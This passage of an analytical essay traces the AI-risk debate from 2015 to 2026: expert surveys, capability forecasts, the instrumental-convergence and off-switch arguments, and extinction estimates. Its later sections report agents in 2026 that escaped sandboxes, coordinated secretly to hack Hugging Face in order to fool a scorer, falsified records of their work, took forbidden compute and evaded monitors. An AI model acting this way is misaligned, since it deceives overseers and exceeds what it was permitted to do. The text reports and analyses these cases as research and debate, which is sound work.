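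The claim would not be very reassuring even if it were true. If nobody can do useful work until ten years before the danger arrives, and a solution takes 25 years, then the solution will come 15 years late however motivated everyone is. The only remedy would be to delay the dangerous systems, but Ng has always opposed slowing AI down.

### Etzioni's survey of AI researchers

Oren Etzioni, another member of the AAAI panel and by then the head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter with data. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for long and significant contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the survey gave the definition of superintelligence in Bostrom's book, which covers wisdom and social skills as well as science, followed by the question "When do you think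 we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41%) answered.

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under a headline denying that experts think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He counted anything more than 25 years off as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and 92.5% of the answers fell into that category.

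The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni had not asked his respondents about a threat, but Bostrom had. Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Etzioni had counted Russell among the unworried because Russell answered "more than 25 years" in his survey. Bostrom expected superintelligence later than the typical respondent to his surveys did, and had written in his book that he was not claiming we were "on the threshold of a big breakthrough". Dafoe and Russell added that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore climate change.

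They were right about what the survey could support. Two Fellows could both tick "more than 25 years" even if one expected superintelligence in 30 years and thought it could easily kill everyone, while the other expected it in 500 years and thought it would be harmless. The survey is evidence about whether superintelligence was near in 2016, but it doesn't show whether the Fellows thought it dangerous or wanted anyone to start work.

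The survey's predictions about dates have held up so far. The first ten years ended in March 2026 without superintelligence, as all 80 respondents had expected. The survey would have been a good reason to doubt any advocate who told the public in 2016 that superintelligence would arrive within a decade, but Bostrom and Russell had not said that.

The figures Dafoe and Russell cite also need care. Only 29 of the 100 researchers Bostrom surveyed replied, and the 15% combines merely bad outcomes with catastrophes. They also joked that Etzioni's headline could have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, but his survey didn't let the Fellows answer that it might or might not happen.

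Etzioni published a conciliatory response in November, in which he apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said he had also apologised to Bostrom directly. He still thought that scientists should judge the risk from data and that his article had offered some. He agreed with Dafoe and Russell that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said "time will tell" about their remaining differences.

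A report that year from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, took a similar view to the 20 Fellows who answered "never". It stated that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell complained that the report offered no argument for this, and asked what evidence there could be that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He may have read too much into a sentence about robots "in the movies". But he and Dafoe gave a good example of experts wrongly ruling something out. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Within 24 hours, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. Experts have also predicted advances too early, as Good did with his date of 1978, so the example is a reason for wide margins of error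 in both directions.

### One per cent of eight billion people

Advocates also point to the size of the possible loss. If there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone, and about 8 billion people are alive, the expected loss is 80 million deaths, roughly the number who died in the Second World War. Research that cut the chance from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation. At $1 million a life, far less than American regulators use when they assess safety rules, that research would be worth $8 trillion.

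The calculation assumes that the research works. If Ng was right that nobody could do anything useful, the chance stays at 1% and the research is worth nothing, no matter how many people there are to save.

Critics also object more generally that tiny probabilities of vast losses can justify anything. In 2013 Bostrom supposed that the future could hold at least 10¹⁶ human lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ lives, or 100 million. On this reasoning, a project that will almost certainly achieve nothing can be worth more than curing malaria. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the deal look good. Pascal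 should clearly keep his wallet, but philosophers still disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong.

The advocates reply that their estimates are not tiny. The 15% that Dafoe and Russell cited is the wrong figure for extinction, but later surveys that asked researchers about extinction directly have produced figures of several per cent. People insure their houses against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening in any given year. The first calculation counted only people alive today, so its large total does not depend on trillions of future lives.

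I think few critics would dispute the arithmetic, but many reject the 1% estimate. Someone who puts the chance at one in a billion gets an expected loss of eight deaths, and can reasonably give priority to other problems.

### The forecasts of late 2026

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its researchers record how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then work out the length of task that a model completes half the time, which they call its time horizon. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling about every 3.6 months.

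Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. A person works roughly 2,000 hours a year, which is 74 times 27 hours, or a little over six doublings. If the trend continued, by autumn 2028 models would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person a year.

Two analyses give reasons not to take that date literally. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative analysis, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single figure.

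A bigger problem is that much real work has no answer that a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were still improving at this, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

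Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the sharpest criticism, using figures from OpenAI and Google about the work their own staff give to AI. Naam compares them with a projection that the best models would complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time by September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. Some of the gap exists because Naam used a projection rather than METR's own measurement, which was about three hours at 80% for a leading model in May. But three hours is still about 15 times OpenAI's figure, so forecasts based on the chart alone are likely to be too early.

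Forecasters have nevertheless tended to expect advances later than they came. Between April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict the length of tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026), and METR had already measured 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) decided by March that forecasts made in January were much too conservative. Cotra had guessed that AI would complete 24-hour tasks half the time by the end of the year. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to that, but it is based on harder tasks.

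The same panel gave much later dates for AGI. The Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, gave a median date of 2047.

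Since the panel answered, METR has studied how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic had METR redact some of the evidence. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in November Patel announced a change of mind and cited the study. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI that matches the best human experts in every field by 2030.

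A doubling of speed would lead to an intelligence explosion only if progress kept accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the study as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. More capable AI can do more of the research work, but experiments also need computing power, and a shortage of it could still slow progress. Davidson calls an explosion "far from inevitable". Continued acceleration is also the weak step in Good's argument, and there is now some data about it.

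Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is doubtful for similar reasons. In a conversation that Patel (2026) published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI research would feed on itself in this way within three years, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50% and thought AI research slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027. According to Patel, they agreed that the difference between their odds was not huge and that the world needs a plan either way.

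The table applies Russell's timing argument to these dates. The forecasts are for somewhat different events, and none is quite superintelligence, which could come later. Nobody knows how long alignment will take, so the table shows both a slow solution and a fast one.

| Forecast | Date | Latest start for a 25-year solution | Latest start for a 5-year solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts' median if AGI comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2025 | 2045 |
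| Erdil's median for full automation | 2040 | 2015 | 2035 |
| Patel, AI as good as the best experts in every field | 2030 | 2005 | 2025 |

If Erdil is right about the date and alignment takes 25 years, work on it had to begin in 2015, the year Ng made his remark about Mars.

### Which versions of "too far off" survive

Ng's "hundreds of years" estimate has lost most of its support. It has not been refuted, since the median expert on the panel still left a 20% chance that AGI will not exist by 2100, but it would now be reckless to plan on having centuries. His other claim, that nobody knows how to work on the problem, is even weaker, because researchers can now study misbehaviour directly in capable systems.

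A more modest version of the objection is still plausible. Many informed people expect neither AGI nor an intelligence explosion in the next few years, and the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in real work gives them good reason. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still argues for treating AI as a normal technology, whose effects spread gradually as people adapt to it. But Narayanan makes an exception for a break in the trend, such as AI that improves itself, which is the case the advocates are worried about. These doubts are a good answer to predictions of extinction by 2030, but a weak reason to delay alignment research, which could easily take longer than a few years.

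LeCun's old position, that people should talk about the danger but not yet act, also survives in a narrower form. Erdil wants a plan now but thinks it is too early to pause AI development. These views are consistent, because pausing too early would delay everything useful AI could do, while doing research too early would waste some money.

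## 2017 to 2022: would a machine have any motive to harm us?

Other critics objected that a machine would have no reason to harm people. Unlike Ng's objection, this one did not depend on when superintelligence would arrive. Samuel had said in 1960 that machines have no will. In the late 2010s Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun made a similar argument from biology, saying that the drive to dominate comes from evolution and that machines did not evolve.

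### The argument from evolution

Pinker complained briefly in 2015 that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" (quoted in Shermer, 2017, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*). He thought AI could just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no urge to dominate anyone.

The full argument appears in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal must come from elsewhere. Human goals come from natural selection, which is competitive, so our brains combine reasoning with an appetite for beating rivals and amassing resources. Engineers don't have to copy that combination. A designed mind might resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity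 to barbecue themselves for people to eat. Pinker compares the fear of clever machines to a fear that jet planes, which already fly better than eagles, will someday swoop down and seize our cattle.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, added evidence from animals in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* in September 2019. They argued that intelligence, like horns, helps an animal survive but does not create a drive to dominate. Orangutans are among the cleverest animals and live mostly alone. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun concluded that the urge to dominate goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. They still thought AI could do harm, and could imagine armies of superintelligent robots fighting a third world war, but under human command.

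This is a good answer to the films. It also answers Moravec's comparison, which Joy had borrowed, between intelligent machines and a superior species that displaces an inferior one, since natural selection made species compete. But Pinker concedes more to the advocates than he seems to notice. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which is nearly Pinker's own claim. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which does not begin to avoid addresses divisible by 17 as it gets better at driving. If intelligence alone does not make a machine want power, there is no reason to expect it to make the machine kind, so the danger depends on the machine's goals and what it would do to achieve them.

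Pinker knew that people warning about AI worried less about power-hungry robots than about machines given badly stated goals. He called those scenarios self-refuting because they assume that people could build an all-powerful machine but would foolishly give it control of the universe without testing it, and that the machine could rewire human brains but not grasp what its owners meant. He argued that working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, and that only in a television comedy does a robot respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it.

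He was right about comprehension, since the chatbots of 2026 seldom make that sort of mistake. But this argument clashes with his first one. If being smart is not the same as wanting something, a machine can understand what people want without wanting it too. Russell gives much the same reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that no program could be clever enough to subvert society to achieve its goals without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell answers that the program may fully understand the trouble, but will not count it as a problem if people left what they value out of its goals.

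As for foolish owners, Pinker argues in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that laws, norms and institutions restrain technology and that prophets of doom underrate them. Rich countries have long been able to put a government camera in every bar and bedroom, but democracies have not done it. Russell replied that a culture of safety consists of people who point out possible failures and find ways to prevent them, so it is odd to cite that culture as a reason for them to keep quiet.

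The premise that machines did not evolve may not stay true, either. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) cites the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who warn that AI able to evolve might pose risks long before it reached human level. Programs that copied themselves with variations and competed for computing power would face the kind of selection that Pinker says made humans ambitious.

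### Fetching the coffee

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where several of the field's best-known researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Elliot Olds, a commenter, began by pointing out that people who worry about AI seeking power expect it to do so because power is useful, not because it would enjoy power. An AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market will resist shutdown, because shutdown would end its earnings.

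Russell reduced this to a toy problem in which a robot earns a reward only by fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that someone nearby will switch the robot off, and it has a button that would disable that person first. Russell called it "a simple mathematical observation" that the best plan for getting the coffee must include pressing the button, even though the robot has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

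Suppose that fetching the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, nothing else is worth anything, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If the robot ignores the danger, its expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it first makes the switch-off impossible, its expected reward is 1, a gain of 0.1. With a 1% chance of a switch-off, it would still gain 0.01. The same is true of a robot that cures cancer or calculates digits of pi, and similar reasoning applies to acquiring resources. This is the simplest form of instrumental convergence, which Russell summed up in the slogan that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made the argument in 2008.

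Zador asked who had decided that attacking people was the best solution. Unless the robot is all-powerful, he wrote, an attack is risky, because people will retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. If it is all-powerful, it has countless gentler options, such as a force field around the off switch. He compared the killer coffee robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and answers 642 and −638.

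The objection has some force, because Russell's toy problem assumes that resisting carries no risk. Suppose instead that the robot's attempt to disable the person fails 15% of the time, and that each failure ruins the errand. Resisting is then worth 0.85, less than the 0.9 the robot gets by leaving the person alone. Russell replied that he had described the best solution to the problem as he had defined it, and that changing the problem did not make his answer wrong. That is correct, but real machines face the changed problem, in which resisting can fail.

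But Zador's numbers would change if the robot became more capable, because it would fail less often. If its chance of failure fell to 5%, resisting would be worth 0.95 and it would resist. A robot that left people alone while it was weak would therefore stop them once it was strong, even though its goal had not changed. Russell also pointed out that the force field was not reassuring, since a machine that nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

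The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, later complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that nobody in the exchange had noticed the question they should have been debating. That question was how probable it is, given the real world and the goals a system might plausibly have, that seeking power is the best policy or that training produces a system that seeks power. Russell's example shows that the probability is above zero, but it cannot show that the probability is high. Thorstad doubts the advocates on this point too.

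### LeCun's brakes

LeCun said he understood the argument perfectly well. He thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines but "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". Cars without brakes would kill people, he wrote, but why would anyone leave out the brakes? He listed five protections:

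1. Once the robot has brought the coffee, it no longer has a reason to stay on.
2. Designers would put safeguards into the objective from the start.
3. They would be able to add new ones when the machine misbehaved in a way they had not foreseen.
4. Even the most intelligent machine is physically vulnerable, just as a virus with no intelligence at all can kill a person.
5. A second machine, designed only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

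The first protection works for errands that end, but Olds's stock-market trader has a task that never ends. The second works only against actions the designers thought to penalize. If the robot loses 1 point for disabling the person, then resisting that way is worth 1 − 1 = 0, and it will leave the person alone whatever the chance of a switch-off. But if it can lock the kitchen door instead, or persuade the person to go home early, it gets its full reward of 1 with no penalty. Richard Mallah, another participant, said that there were too many such caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies had strong incentives to sell AI before they had got it right.

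Most of the argument was about the third protection. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his case, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that was not very smart but reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable, because the company had noticed the bad effects and corrected them, as societies do when they amend a law. He expected machines to be much easier to correct than people or companies, since engineers can change a machine's objective directly.

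LeCun suggested that he and Russell agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's objectives when something goes wrong. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine that was powerful enough to threaten everyone and had bad objectives that could not be changed. LeCun wrote that such threats "have to be explicitly designed". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since nobody set up oil companies to endanger humanity.

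Russell's argument is stronger in this part of the exchange. LeCun assumed that engineers would naturally keep the ability to correct a machine. But a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee will fetch less of it after someone retrains it to make tea, so it has the same reason to prevent retraining as to prevent being switched off. Having a reason to prevent retraining doesn't make it able to, and in 2019 no machine was close to having that ability.

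Yoshua Bengio, who had drawn LeCun and Russell into the argument, tried to summarize it fairly. He thought they disagreed about whether people could handle the differences between a machine's values and their own. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing the problem, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk. Bengio was hopeful, but he worried that as machines became more powerful, their mistakes would do more harm and leave less time to react. He also feared that people might misuse AI to gain power, which could happen without superintelligence or a machine with motives.

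LeCun fell back on the argument that there was nothing yet to discuss. He wrote that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, they were "arguing about the sex of angels".

### A robot that is unsure what people want

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed that AI researchers abandon what he called the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He argued that the machine should instead aim at whatever people want, while remaining unsure what that is.

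*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had explained why such a machine might let people switch it off. In the game, a robot has thought of a plan and can carry it out without asking, switch itself off, or tell a person about the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot wants whatever is good for the person but does not know whether the plan is good.

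Suppose a good plan is worth 1 to the person, a bad plan −1, and a switched-off robot 0. The robot is 60% confident its plan is good. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it waits for the person to decide, and the person always judges correctly, only a good plan goes ahead, so the expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The robot therefore does better by its own standards if it defers. The next table adds more confident robots and a person who decides wrongly 20% of the time.

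| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting without asking | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Value of waiting if the person errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result for a person who never errs. Waiting for that person's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad, because the decision carries information about the plan. The unsure robot therefore treats being switched off as evidence that its plan was bad, whereas a coffee robot in the standard model treats it as an accident to avoid.

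The last column shows where the idea fails. A robot that is 95% confident, and knows that the person errs one time in five, does better by ignoring the person. Sometimes that is the right choice, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. But a superintelligent machine might judge all of us to be as unreliable as toddlers. It would also have less reason to defer as it learned more about human wishes and became less uncertain.

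In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues criticised the original for its unrealistic assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes, and set out to analyse the game without those assumptions. A bigger limitation is that the developers of the leading models of 2026 have not followed this plan. They still train their models largely by rewarding results, which is much closer to the standard model.

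### The Hugging Face breach

The autonomous machines LeCun was waiting for now exist, at least in software. Agents built on language models work for hours without supervision, and in 2026 some did things nobody had asked for. Until then, nearly all the evidence about machine motives came from artificial tests, like most of the studies Uuk and colleagues graded.

The most serious case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software and had loosened their usual safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

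The agents had already found a way to work out the answers to their test, although Cotra had assumed that they wanted to steal them. But they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer so they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reveals that the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their results.

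The breach resembles the coffee robot more closely than any earlier case. OpenAI found that some agents drifted from their own tasks and began gathering access, information and login credentials that might be useful to the group, though nobody had given them those aims. The breach also weakens LeCun's first protection, because many agents had the right answer for days but carried on because they thought it might not be enough.

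The most innocent explanation is that the agents did as they were told. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward said that the system "was asked to do something, and it did it", by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied in the same article that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task, though he did not think the model had developed malicious goals of its own. OpenAI's later account supports Hobbhahn. One agent noted in its reasoning that its instructions did not cover an attack on an outside company, and paused, but it went ahead when another agent told it to. Pinker expected a brilliant machine to understand what people meant, and this agent's note shows that it did.

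Part of the innocent explanation still holds. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Training had taught the agents to persist and given them little reason to stop. OpenAI also found that its normal product settings could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test.

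The agents were trying to get a pass mark and showed no wish to rule anyone. Some refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Others volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, and Cotra saw several of these agents end their runs early, which is evidence against a survival instinct. Cotra still found the episode frightening. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false records of what an agent had done. These were meant to fool the scorer, but the same tricks could deceive people. Cotra fears that more ambitious agents would set up a hidden presence inside an AI company, because it would be useful for almost any purpose.

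### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have published many smaller cases, some of which look much less sinister on inspection. Fortune (2026) describes an Anthropic model that escaped from its test environment and emailed a researcher, but the researchers had told it to try to escape. An OpenAI model got around its restrictions to post test results on GitHub, a public website, though OpenAI had told it to use an internal channel. The test's public instructions conflicted with OpenAI's, so the model may simply have followed the wrong ones.

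An October article in the same magazine, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, put the number of cases OpenAI had published at 19. Reuters reported more troubling behaviour at the company in 2026. In internal testing, an agent left notes describing how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints, and in separate tests monitoring systems reportedly became disconnected. This behaviour comes closer to tampering with an off switch. However, a monitor can fail by accident, and an agent may want fewer constraints only because they interfere with its task. The second explanation would not be very reassuring, because the coffee robot resists being switched off for the same reason. It was not known at the time whether these incidents were linked to the Hugging Face breach.

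A case that METR described is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. During a test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 used up its credits for an online service, found free computing power elsewhere on the internet and passed. It had recognised that this broke the instructions. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to acquire resources such as computing power. But the model is not known to have sought it for anything except the test, and over-eagerness explains the case at least as well as ambition does.

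### Working for the grader

Even if AI systems do not want power, they may want reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) tested this possibility on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a single training run. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions sided with the grader more often. Training by reward had apparently taught the model to care about the reward itself, or at least about whatever would earn it.

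That fits the Hugging Face breach, where the agents went to great lengths to score well, but it does not prove that reward-seeking caused the breach. The researchers had implanted the beliefs, and the training run included no safety training, so a finished product might behave differently. Siding with a grader is also very different from seeking domination, though Russell would say that this depends on what the system is able to do to the grader.

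Things other than the score also influenced the agents in the breach. OpenAI found that some of them objected to particular tactics. One proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, but flagged the idea as an ethical concern and asked the others to approve or veto it. The reply was not to send the email without explicit consent. Some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

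These agents were acting on something like a scruple, and they gained no power by it. It is worrying that their objections did not stop the wider group, which kept moving further outside its assigned tasks. Training had probably made matters worse, since unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the breach. OpenAI believes this communication began innocently, when agents that had learned to work in teams also did so on tasks they were supposed to do alone.

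GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released after the breach, is the best evidence so far for LeCun's claim that engineers can design bad drives out. OpenAI used the breach to design a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach, did so 48% of the time without the public product's safeguards, and that Astra never did. That is a large improvement in a few months, and LeCun had predicted this kind of repair. But under his method, people must notice a bad effect before they can correct it. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not realise what these signs meant.

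## How likely is extinction? Estimates and their critics since 2016

Nobody can work out a probability of extinction from an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents did things nobody had asked for. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but there is no record of how many civilisations survived building superintelligence, so every figure for extinction from AI depends on judgement. Critics who call the figures made up are right on that point. Researchers have tried to make the judgement more careful by breaking the question into steps, surveying large numbers of experts and holding forecasting tournaments.

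AI researchers call a personal estimate a "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". People on LessWrong were using the term by 2009 as shorthand and something of a dark joke, and it spread in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. LeCun's p(doom) is below 0.01%, Bengio's was about 20% in 2023, and Yampolskiy's is above 99.9%.

A p(doom) means very little without a definition, a time frame and a list of assumptions, because the people giving these figures are not all answering the same question. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, put the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chance of most people dying at only about 20%. Some estimates assume that somebody builds superintelligence, and others include the chance that nobody does. Some have no time limit, while Evan Hubinger of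 Anthropic gave a figure of more than 10% in September 2026 for a single decade. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gave a figure of more than 50% on his own view of the evidence, and 10–20% after allowing for the opinions of people who disagreed with him.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith spelled out all three in 2021. His calculation estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070, not only extinction. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

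| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
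| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth premise is a big step, because a world that had suffered a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would have strong reasons to act. Carlsmith thought people might well contain the problem then, through recalls, new laws or even a global ban.

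The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If a pessimist raises the third and fifth premises from 40% to 80% each, the product rises fourfold, to 20.6%. If an optimist lowers the same two premises to 10%, it falls to 0.3%. These estimates differ by a factor of 64, even though the two people agree on every other premise. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood.

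Companies now sell systems that plan, act on their own and outperform most experts at some kinds of research and hacking, so many readers would treat the first two premises as nearly certain. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives an estimate of 9.9%.

Yudkowsky argues that multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost anything look unlikely, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any step more than 80% or 90%, so each extra step lowers the result. Ten steps at 80% give 11%, even if the person who estimated them would have called the conclusion likely when asked directly. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened when they estimate a later one. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, the usual safeguards would have failed, and a complete failure would be more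 likely than it looks today. A catastrophe could also happen without one of the premises being true. Carlsmith accepted this last point, treated the product as a lower bound, and would have added a percentage point or two.

Critics can make the opposite complaint, that the probability of every premise is too high. Somebody who has spent months on a story of disaster finds each part of it easy to picture. Carlsmith worried about this too, and noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues already concerned about it. Because the probabilities are multiplied together, small exaggerations compound. If each of the six is 1.25 times what it should be, the product is almost four times too high, and the right answer is 1.3%.

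Carlsmith tried to guard against the effect of long chains of premises by restating the argument with only three, at 65%, 35% and 20%. This again gave about 5%, but he had chosen both sets of numbers and was trying to keep them consistent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without publishing new figures for the premises, so it is hard to tell what changed his mind. The calculation is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for estimating the risk.

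### Asking thousands of AI researchers

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) tried to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach, at about 18,500 working email addresses, and offered $50 for a reply. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Grace runs AI Impacts, the research group behind this survey and smaller rounds in 2016 and 2022.

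Respondents estimated the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent answered one of three versions of the question, assigned at random.

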